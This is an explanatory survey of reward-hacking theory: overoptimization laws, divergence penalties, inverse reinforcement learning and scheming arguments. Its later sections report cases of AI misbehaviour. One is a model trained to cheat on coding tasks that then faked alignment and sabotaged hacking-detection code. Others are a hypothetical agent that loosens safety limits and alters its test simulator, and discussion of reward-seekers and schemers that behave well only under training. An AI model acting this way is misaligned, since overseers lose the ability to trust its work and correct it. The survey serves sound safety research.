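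Results this strong give developers little guidance. They apply equally to a nearly perfect proxy and a terrible one, because a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to produce those policies. The definition is also symmetric, so a proxy counts as hackable when excellent behaviour scores badly. A reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because solving climate change would earn no points, though a dishwashing robot will not learn to do that. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and they note that in practice developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking with some care. The theorem does show that developers cannot write a narrow reward for a narrow task and be certain that it will never conflict with broader values.

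### The rise and fall of true reward

Developers needed to know how far they could optimize a proxy before doing harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's choices between pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict them, and then train a language model to score well on the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this optimization continues. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimize a language model against a proxy and use the gold model to measure its true reward.

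They used two methods of optimization. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model to raise its proxy score, and best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the model using KL divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) over the new policy's responses, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and original policies give to a response. For best-of-n sampling, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

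With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. As d grows, true reward rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. True reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, true reward returns to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak.

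Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data and did not derive them from theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The constant β fell smoothly as the proxy models grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimization. Adding a penalty on KL divergence to the training objective, a standard precaution, helped no more than stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

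*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. None of this work covers errors in human judgements, because the gold model is correct by definition. The next section covers what can be inferred from people's choices about the reward behind them.

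Four years after the measurements, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived the square-root relationship in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, and the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to ln n, so the gain grows like the square root of the KL divergence. They also prove that no method can gain more than σ√(2K) with a KL divergence of K.

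They add a second limit. If developers have M human comparisons, the gain can't exceed about σ√(2 ln M), however far they move the model. Squaring M, for example from 300,000 comparisons to 90 billion, doubles ln M and so raises this ceiling by only 41%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest proxy, against 57% for M, but ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%. For larger proxies trained on error-free labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better than ln M.

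This theory explains why true reward rises and reaches a ceiling, but not why it then falls. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's true reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such an estimate further may stop helping, but on average it does no harm. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from errors that real reward models make and an ideal one would not.

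### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome of optimizing a proxy reward depends on how rare the reward model's large errors are. In the paper, the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is a response's true utility and X is the reward model's error. Training maximizes the average of U minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base model. The error distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows, and a light tail otherwise, as in a normal distribution.

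When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, yet are no more useful than the base model. Suppose the base model produces one kind of nonsense with probability 10^(−12), and the reward model overrates it by 10^6. A new policy produces this nonsense 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by 0.001 × 10^6 = 1,000. Raising the probability of such outputs from q to a small p adds about p ln(p/q) to the KL divergence, which here is 0.001 × ln(10^9), or about 0.02 nats. Choosing the better of two responses produces a divergence nearly ten times as large. A KL penalty therefore does little to prevent the change, even though users get nonsense once in a thousand responses and no benefit in the rest.

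If errors of 10^9 occur with probability 10^(−18), the policy can obtain the same 1,000 by producing them once in a million responses, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.00003 nats. Light tails prevent this. If the probability of an error of size x falls like e^(−x), a policy can still gain 1,000 by producing errors of size 1,000/p in a share p of its responses. But the divergence is then about 1,000 nats, whatever the value of p, because the logarithm of an error's probability falls in proportion to its size.

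Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true utility are independent, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, then true utility grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The rewards mostly resembled a bell curve, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Random samples rarely contain extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for inputs that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a policy can gain a large reward with almost no KL divergence.

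These findings don't show that RLHF is safe. Gao and colleagues had already pointed out that if a proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimization raises the true reward by less than the proxy indicates but never lowers it. In their experiments the gold reward fell, which they blamed mainly on the reward models' failures on responses unlike their training data. Such errors are not independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues accept that independence probably fails in practice. Their positive theorem therefore does not cover the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Their negative theorem describes a danger that the two reward models seem not to have, and it proves only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. It does offer one practical lesson, which is to limit the reward, because a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail.

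### Stronger penalties

KL divergence is a weak safeguard because it depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an output has become. In the example, the nonsense became a billion times more likely, but the logarithm of a billion is only about 21. Chi-squared divergence (χ²) averages the ratio itself and subtracts one, so for the same change it is 0.001 × 10^9, or about a million.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this difference into a guarantee. Unlike Skalse and colleagues, they ask only that the proxy have a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that a base policy encounters. They count it as hacking only if optimization leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. They prove that

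true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where each gain is relative to the base policy and in units of that reward's standard deviation under it. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved.

Suppose in the earlier example that the nonsense is the reward model's only error. The error's variance is then 10^12 × 10^(−12) = 1. If true utility also has a variance of 1 and is independent of the error, r is about 0.71. The proxy gain of 1,000 is 707 standard deviations, and the penalty term is also 707, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement from this policy, which a KL penalty would have allowed.

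The guarantee requires an estimate of r, which is hard to obtain when the true reward is unknown. It also requires measuring divergence between the situations the policies reach, not just between the actions they choose in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step, to save money, stayed close to the base policy's actions but pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The following table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

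| Training method | Glucose control (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 | same as on actions |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | same as on actions |

For glucose, nearly all of the improvement came from including situations in the measure of divergence, and little from replacing KL with χ². The chatbot's task ends after one response, so including situations makes no difference, and χ² was ahead by only 0.13. That is less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, although the χ² runs varied less. The experiments are stronger evidence for the theorem's warning about long tasks than for choosing χ² over KL. The warning matters more as language models work as agents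 that take many steps in a row.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, derived the χ² penalty from the theory of learning from a fixed dataset. For each response, they divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the model that generated the data. The average of this ratio over the policy's responses is the policy's coverage coefficient, which equals the χ² divergence plus one. If a policy always gives a kind of answer that the data-generating model gave one time in a thousand, its coverage coefficient is 1,000, and the data contain few examples of such answers to judge the policy by.

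The amount of data that standard methods need can depend on the worst coefficient of any policy the learner might choose, because a badly covered policy may look excellent by mistake. Huang and colleagues prove that their method needs an amount that depends only on the coefficient of the policy it is compared with. The resulting model is also never much worse than the original. The method uses pessimism, which means it rates a response lower when the data contain little information about it. It can be implemented by changing one line of code in Direct Preference Optimization, a common way to train on people's choices without a separate reward model. The proof assumes that people's choices follow a standard formula based on a hidden reward. Huang and colleagues also show that no method can offer the same guarantee for more general preferences.

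This work gives developers a reason to prefer one penalty over another and an easy way to try it, which is more than the impossibility theorems offer. But neither paper reports that a developer has adopted its method for a released model. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues still described a cap on KL divergence from a reference policy as the consensus recipe. That practice began as a rule of thumb, and theory has so far done more to explain its limits than to replace it.

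### Two arguments that hacking is inevitable

Two papers from March 2026 claim broader impossibility results than earlier work. In one of them, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmström and Milgrom's theorem to AI. In their model, a task has several kinds of quality, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the system divides a fixed amount of effort among all of them. They conclude that the system will always put too little effort into the qualities the evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method.

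The conclusion that optimization leads to neglect of unmeasured qualities depends on assuming that training adds weight to the measured qualities and none to the others. With a fixed budget of effort, neglect then follows almost immediately. Finite evaluation alone is not enough, because a single score equal to the designer's true objective also reduces N qualities to one number, and optimizing it causes no distortion. The model also assumes that each quality requires separate effort. If understanding a program better improves both its test results and its unmeasured readability, rewarding the tests may improve both. Distortion is measured against an ideal division of effort, so a distorted system can still be far better than it was before training.

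Wang and Huang also argue that hacking gets worse without limit as systems gain tools. Pairs of tools can interact, so with T tools there may be around T²/2 qualities to check. If evaluators can check ten per tool, they can cover everything for 10 tools, about 20% for 100 tools and 2% for 1,000. The falling coverage is plausible, but it doesn't imply growing harm. The proof relies on distortion always increasing as coverage falls, and in their own model it doesn't have to. For example, there might be 100 equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and training might double the weight of every measured quality relative to the rest. With 50 measured, the system loses about 5% of the achievable value. With only one measured, it loses about 0.5%, because only that one quality draws extra effort away from the others. The harm depends on how strongly the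 evaluation rewards the qualities it covers and how important the rest are, neither of which can be determined by counting qualities.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a highly capable system that maximizes a fixed proxy for how good outcomes are. In its example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and must reduce outages and pass simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid this particular trick, but the theorem concerns how much information they would need to put into the proxy to exclude all such tricks in advance.

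In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the designers don't know which outcomes the system will be able to bring about. The proxy must therefore contain a safe choice for each set of outcomes that might be attainable. The information required is at least the number of bits needed to point to a safe outcome, divided by the probability that a given outcome is attainable. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designers want safety 90% of the time, pointing to a safe outcome takes about 8.5 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 8.5 billion bits, or about a gigabyte, which is feasible. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that pointing to a single safe outcome could take terabytes.

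The crucial assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is bad would not help predict whether similar ones are bad. Learning from examples would then be hopeless, for the same reason as in the no-free-lunch theorem. The paper relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes that share a reward, but the groups remain independent of one another. To keep the requirement large, it also assumes that a whole group is no easier to reach than one of its members. But if designers can describe a broad group of acceptable outcomes that the system can nearly always reach, such as a grid that runs much as it does now, the second factor shrinks to about one.

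The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the system optimizes it perfectly. Marklund and colleagues say designers can change either condition, by updating the proxy as they learn or by limiting optimization. They prove that with limited optimization, even a proxy containing very little information can do better than acting without any. This agrees with the rise that Gao and colleagues measured before the fall. The theorem is best understood as a warning against one design, a perfect maximizer of a fixed proxy. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it applies to today's models, whose training stops early.

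### Hacking that spreads

These theorems concern how a system's behaviour scores on a proxy and on the true reward, but they don't deal with what else a system learns when it learns to cheat. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the training tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

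Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it continued to misbehave when working as an agent. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. The difference must come from how the model generalized from its own cheating, because the flawed tests, the cheating, and the gap between proxy and true reward that the theorems are about were the same with either prompt. How a model generalizes depends on its inductive bias, and no theorem predicted this result.

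## Inferring goals from behaviour

If designers can't write down the right reward, a machine might work it out from what people do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Given some behaviour, IRL looks for a reward that would explain it, which reverses the ordinary reinforcement learning problem of finding the behaviour that earns the most reward. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and suggested using IRL to teach machines by example and to find out what people or animals are pursuing.

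They also described its main difficulty, which is that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a constant reward, which is consistent with any behaviour because every action earns the same amount.

Economists had already met this difficulty when they tried to infer people's preferences from series of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the economic results to papers from 1993 and 1994. Developers began training language models on human choices more than twenty years later, so this is the clearest case of theory anticipating an alignment problem.

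### Different rewards, same behaviour

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell gave a recipe for changing a reward without changing the best behaviour, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the person moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. This is known as reward shaping. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. In the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on nothing but the starting state. Every plan from that state changes in value by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best.

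For example, suppose a person is either at home or in a café, and each hour they can stay or move. The true reward is 1 for each hour spent staying in the café and 0 for anything else. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 at home and 10 in the café.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Walk to the café | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay in the café | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
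| Walk home | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

With either reward, the best policy is to go to the café and stay there. But the true reward describes someone who enjoys being in the café, while the shaped one describes someone who enjoys arriving, hates leaving and gets nothing from being there.

Random variation in the person's choices would not be enough to identify the rewards. There are four unknown rewards, but behaviour provides only two numbers, the probability of moving from each place. In general, behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, the potential, which can take any value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving this in 2002 for a standard model of noisy choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where shaping is still the only ambiguity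 apart from changes to the reward in cases that never arise.

This ambiguity is often harmless. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which Google Maps fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. Any reward that produces the right routes is good enough for recommending routes on familiar roads.

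The ambiguity matters when the surroundings change. Suppose a machine has learned the shaped rewards and attached them to actions, so that it earns 9 for setting off for the café. Then the road closes, and anyone who sets off ends up back at home, but a bus to the café now picks up anyone who waits. Under the true reward, it is better to wait for the bus. The machine instead sets off every hour, earns 9 each time and never arrives. If someone put it in the café, it would walk home so that it could set off again. The mistake was to reward setting off instead of arriving, two things that always went together in the original surroundings.

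Rawat and Rust report that Fu and colleagues demonstrated a failure of this kind in 2018 by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A reward tied to the original body left the robot helpless, but the robot learned to crawl using a reward from a method that learned the shaping term separately. The proof that this method works assumes that actions have predictable results and that the reward depends only on the state.

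Economists usually fill in the missing numbers by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state. A 2026 study of serialized fiction, for example, assumed that a reader who stops gets zero reward from then on. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model may fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when conditions change. Another remedy is to observe the same person in two sufficiently different environments. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that this can determine the reward up to a constant. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks only a reward that leads players to respond to one another as they would under the true one, and shows that observing one fixed pair of strategies may not be enough even for that.

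### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain unknown about the reward function even with unlimited data of various kinds. The table gives its main results for a fixed environment, ignoring events that cannot occur there.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
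|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour with random errors of a known form | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| Comparisons of whole episodes, with random errors of a known form | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Comparisons of parts of episodes, with random errors of a known form | Nothing |
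| Comparisons of parts of episodes, without errors | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |

Oddly, comparisons with errors are more informative than comparisons without them. The usual model of errors is

probability of choosing B over A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G_B − G_A))),

where G is an option's total reward. If people choose B 73% of the time, B is better by 1, and if they choose it 88% of the time, B is better by 2. Someone who never made mistakes would choose B every time, whether it was better by 1 or by 100. Such choices reveal only an order, and an order is not enough when results are uncertain. Knowing that someone prefers good to fair and fair to bad doesn't determine whether they would take a fair result over a coin toss between good and bad. Skalse and colleagues stress that the extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the errors.

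They also show that how an action's reward is divided among its results can matter a great deal in a new environment. If a gamble succeeds half the time, a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as the reverse. If the gamble later succeeds 90% of the time, the first reward averages 1.8 and the second 0.2. Wherever actions have different effects in the new environment, the old data place essentially no limit on the learned reward.

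Developers of language models commonly apply the same formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, to people's choices between two answers to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that such choices determine only differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt does not change the predicted choices, and this is harmless because the language model only has to choose among answers to that prompt.

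Other gaps are more serious. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the learned rewards of two items are comparable only if similar training comparisons link them. If raters compare poems with poems and essays with essays, the data don't determine whether a good poem should score higher than a poor essay. The reward also depends on how developers combine raters' preferences, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). If six raters in ten always prefer A and the other four always prefer B, the formula gives A a slight advantage of 0.41, although no rater's preference is slight.

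The formula also assumes that raters judge behaviour by the reward it collects. They might instead judge how far it fell short of the best available choice, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that this alternative has better identifiability. Neither model allows for raters who are consistently wrong. If raters choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula assigns the flattering answer a reward one unit higher.

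### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without already knowing what kinds of mistakes the person makes. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions with whatever skill and biases the person has. They generously assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer must then infer both the planner and the reward from this behaviour.

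Without further assumptions, any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or hate it and choose badly. Whatever a machine does on that person's behalf, under some reward that fits the evidence it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

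This is a no-free-lunch result, and the usual way round such results is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes both. Any such program can be turned into a description of the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. From a description of the behaviour, a few more instructions are enough to build any of these absurd pairs:

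- a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the person does
- a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the person does

The absurd pairs are therefore longer than the shortest pair that fits by at most a small constant, which depends on the programming language. Reversing both the goal and the way the agent pursues it in the true pair also produces the same behaviour, and the reversed pair is about as long. For example, a chess player who tries to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who tries to lose and is hopeless at losing.

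Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity selects the wrong answer also requires the true pair to be clearly longer than the absurd ones. They conjecture that it is, and give three arguments. First, the true pair has to separate errors from preferences in great detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the true pair would have to specify how much of each price was error. Second, people disagree, between cultures and within them, about which behaviour is rational. Third, after centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple way to extract goals from behaviour.

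### Does simplicity fail?

These arguments show that the true pair is complicated, but they don't show that it is longer than the absurd pairs. The absurd pairs contain a full description of human behaviour, which is complicated too. Perhaps the shortest way to describe a person's behaviour is to describe what they want and how they plan. Each absurd pair would then consist of the true pair plus a few more instructions, and the true pair would be the shortest. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's weight for every additional bit, so an absurd pair 20 bits longer than the true one would have about a millionth of its weight. The proof doesn't exclude this, since it only shows that the absurd pairs are within c bits of the minimum length.

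One of the paper's referees raised a related objection in the reviews released by NIPS (2018). The referee called the assumption about the true pair's complexity strong and unjustified, and asked for an upper limit on the constant. The referee later found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

The best reason to believe the conjecture is that brains may not contain a separate goal and planner. The shortest description of a person's behaviour might then consist of habits, drives and learned associations. Dividing it into wants and errors would take additional information, and a preference for simplicity would give no reason to divide it as people do. This is a plausible claim about brains, not a theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that penalizing slow programs as well as long ones would not exclude the absurd pairs.

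Another objection is that the argument seems to apply equally to physics, where a bare list of everything that happens could replace the laws of nature, yet scientists rely on simplicity with great success. However, physicists can vary the starting conditions and check whether a law still holds. The equivalent test for people would be to change someone's goals without changing how they plan, which can't be done just by observing them.

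### What prior knowledge adds

People infer one another's goals all the time and often agree. Language models trained on human text can now help machines do the same. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses the rule

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal),

and a language model estimates how likely the actions are for each goal. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the idea to a robot and a person who build something together, when the robot can't see the person's target. For each possible target, the language model predicts what the person would do, and the robot favours the targets whose predictions match what it observes. If an action is four times as likely with one goal as with another, two such actions turn even odds into 16 to 1. The factor of four comes from the language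 model's knowledge of how people act, which is the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks.

Success of this kind therefore doesn't refute their theorem. They raise the point themselves, and answer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as roughly rational. They hold that people don't learn these assumptions from observation. That last claim looks too strong given that language models learned from human text, which is full of remarks such as "I meant to exercise but watched television" that distinguish a goal from a mistake.

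Strictly, the theorem covers these remarks too. Speech is behaviour, and the absurd pairs fit it as well as they fit any other behaviour, so treating a remark as an honest report of someone's goals is itself an assumption. But almost everyone accepts that assumption, and a language model can learn it without anyone programming it in. Although the theorem is correct, the practical obstacle is much smaller than it suggests.

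*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors. Skalse and Abate consider an error-free model unrealistic, so the important question is how much error in the model the inference can tolerate. Human text is also an imperfect guide, because people disagree about what is rational and psychologists identified many common biases only recently.

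A language model that can infer people's goals doesn't necessarily pursue them. Its behaviour depends on what its developers reward. Many developers still derive that reward from people's choices with a formula that treats every consistent mistake as a preference, although learning theorists identified this weakness early.

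## Deception and behaviour outside the training distribution

Even if developers choose the right reward, a model can earn it for the wrong reasons. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give two examples from earlier research. A game-playing system rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, where the coin was during training. A program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, instead of signs of the disease. Both did well on cases like their training examples.

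These systems would fail in new conditions by accident, whereas a schemer would fail systematically, because it behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. A reward-seeker, which is less ambitious, works out what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward, and does that. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, an honest model, a reward-seeker and a competent schemer all give the same answers.

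### What a perfect score leaves open

A PAC guarantee can't distinguish these models, because it bounds only their error on the training distribution, and they all have the same error there. More examples from that distribution don't help, because the models agree on those too.

The usual remedy is to widen the training distribution to include cases where the good and bad rules lead to different behaviour. This works for the coin, which designers can put in different places. Højmark and colleagues argue that it may not work for a reward-seeker. If the model also correctly predicts what the grader will reward in the new cases, it scores as well as an honest model would, so training does not penalize it.

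### A bound for changed distributions

Learning theory does have a theorem about new distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published it in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). Let S be the training distribution and T the distribution of new cases. Every rule h in the hypothesis class H satisfies

error on T ≤ error on S + ½d + λ.

The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of error on S and error on T that any single rule in H achieves. The term d is the divergence between the two distributions. Each pair of rules in H disagrees at some rate on cases from S and at some rate on cases from T, and d is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair.

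The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule with the best joint error.

1. On new cases, h errs only where h* errs or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree on new cases at most ½d more often than on training cases.
3. On training cases they disagree only where one of them errs.

The bound is the sum of these terms. If h errs on 2% of training cases, ½d is 5% and λ is 1%, then h errs on at most 8% of new cases. Researchers can estimate the divergence d without knowing the right answers for the new cases, roughly by training a classifier to tell new cases from training cases, but they need some of those answers to estimate λ.

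Suppose H contains an honest rule, which is right everywhere, and a scheming rule, which agrees with it on all training cases and does the opposite on any input that is recognizably new. The scheming rule has no error on S, and λ is zero because the honest rule has no error on either distribution. If all the new cases are recognizable, the two rules disagree on all of them and on none of the training cases, so ½d is 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the scheming rule's error on the new cases is at most 100%. The honest rule gets the same useless guarantee, because the divergence depends on H and the two distributions, not on which rule the learner picked.

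A scheming rule can match an honest rule in training but err on every new case it recognizes as coming from outside training. If a share q of new cases are recognizable in this way, its error on new cases is q. Any guarantee based only on the training error, the class of rules and the distributions must allow for this error, however clever the proof, because those quantities are the same for both rules.

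The solution is to use a hypothesis class without rules that detect new situations. This is hard for large language models, which often detect when someone is testing them. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 was told that its users and a grader preferred different styles of code. The model treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style its users preferred.

### Counting schemers

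If the data can't distinguish honest models from schemers, one might judge which is more likely by comparing how many goals lead to each. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out this "counting argument" in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, from making paperclips to proving theorems, because any such goal gives it a reason to behave well now and gain influence later. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so, other things being equal, training is more likely to produce a schemer.

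Carlsmith did not treat every goal as equally likely. He put more weight on a looser version of the argument, in which scheming is hard to dismiss because so many different goals could lead to it. He estimated about a 25% chance that goal-directed systems capable of scheming would do so if trained with the standard methods of the time.

In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should always overfit, fitting their training data and failing on everything else. Suppose a network has learned the correct yes-or-no labels for its training images, and 1,000 other images remain. All 2^1000 ways to label the remaining images are compatible with the training data, but fewer than one in 10^56 of them are right on at least three-quarters of the images. If training picked a labelling at random, the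 network would do no better than guessing on new images, but real networks do far better. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting gives no reason to expect scheming, and they put its probability at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Defenders of the argument, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the network's weights, because those are what training searches over. These settings are more like programs than lists of labels, and far more of them produce simple functions than complicated ones, so the solutions that generalize can outnumber those that overfit. Chiang and colleagues' experiment supports this reply, since networks with randomly drawn weights generalized well when they fitted the data.

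The reply rescues counting, but at the cost of the original conclusion. Give each description of k bits a weight of 2^(−k), and suppose that the intended goal takes a bits to describe. A long description of a scheming goal has a tiny weight, but long descriptions are also numerous, so the long-term goals together may carry a sizeable share w of the total weight. A schemer also needs s bits of extra machinery to work out that good behaviour in training serves its goal. The odds of a schemer against a model with the intended goal are then

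w × 2^(a − s).

With w = 0.1, a = 50 and s = 30, the odds are about 100,000 to 1 in favour of scheming. With a = 30 and s = 50, they are about 10 million to 1 against it. Nobody knows these lengths for a neural network. They also depend on the description language, as Sterkenburg and colleagues pointed out about simplicity in general.

The argument is missing a premise about the learner's inductive bias, and Belrose and Pope's objection succeeds against any version that leaves it out. But the objection doesn't show that the bias favours honesty. Networks generalize well to new images from the same source as their training images, whereas honest and scheming models differ only on inputs from outside the training distribution.

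*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, lists several guesses about this bias. The bias may favour scheming because a single general goal can produce good behaviour in every situation. A preference for fast computation counts against scheming, because a schemer has to keep working out why it should cooperate. Honesty may have a head start, since human text and developers' own documents make the intended goals prominent before reinforcement learning begins.

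Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a schemer needs some computation amounting to "cooperate only while this serves my goal". If cooperation is always the best strategy in training, the model never uses the "only while" condition, which may fade. That would leave a model that simply pursues reward or something close to it. All of these guesses are plausible, but they support different conclusions and none is quantified.

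### Selection during reinforcement learning

Some researchers now try to calculate part of the bias by modelling how reinforcement learning changes a model's traits. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, made this its main approach to scheming in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). It put tests of existing models second because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

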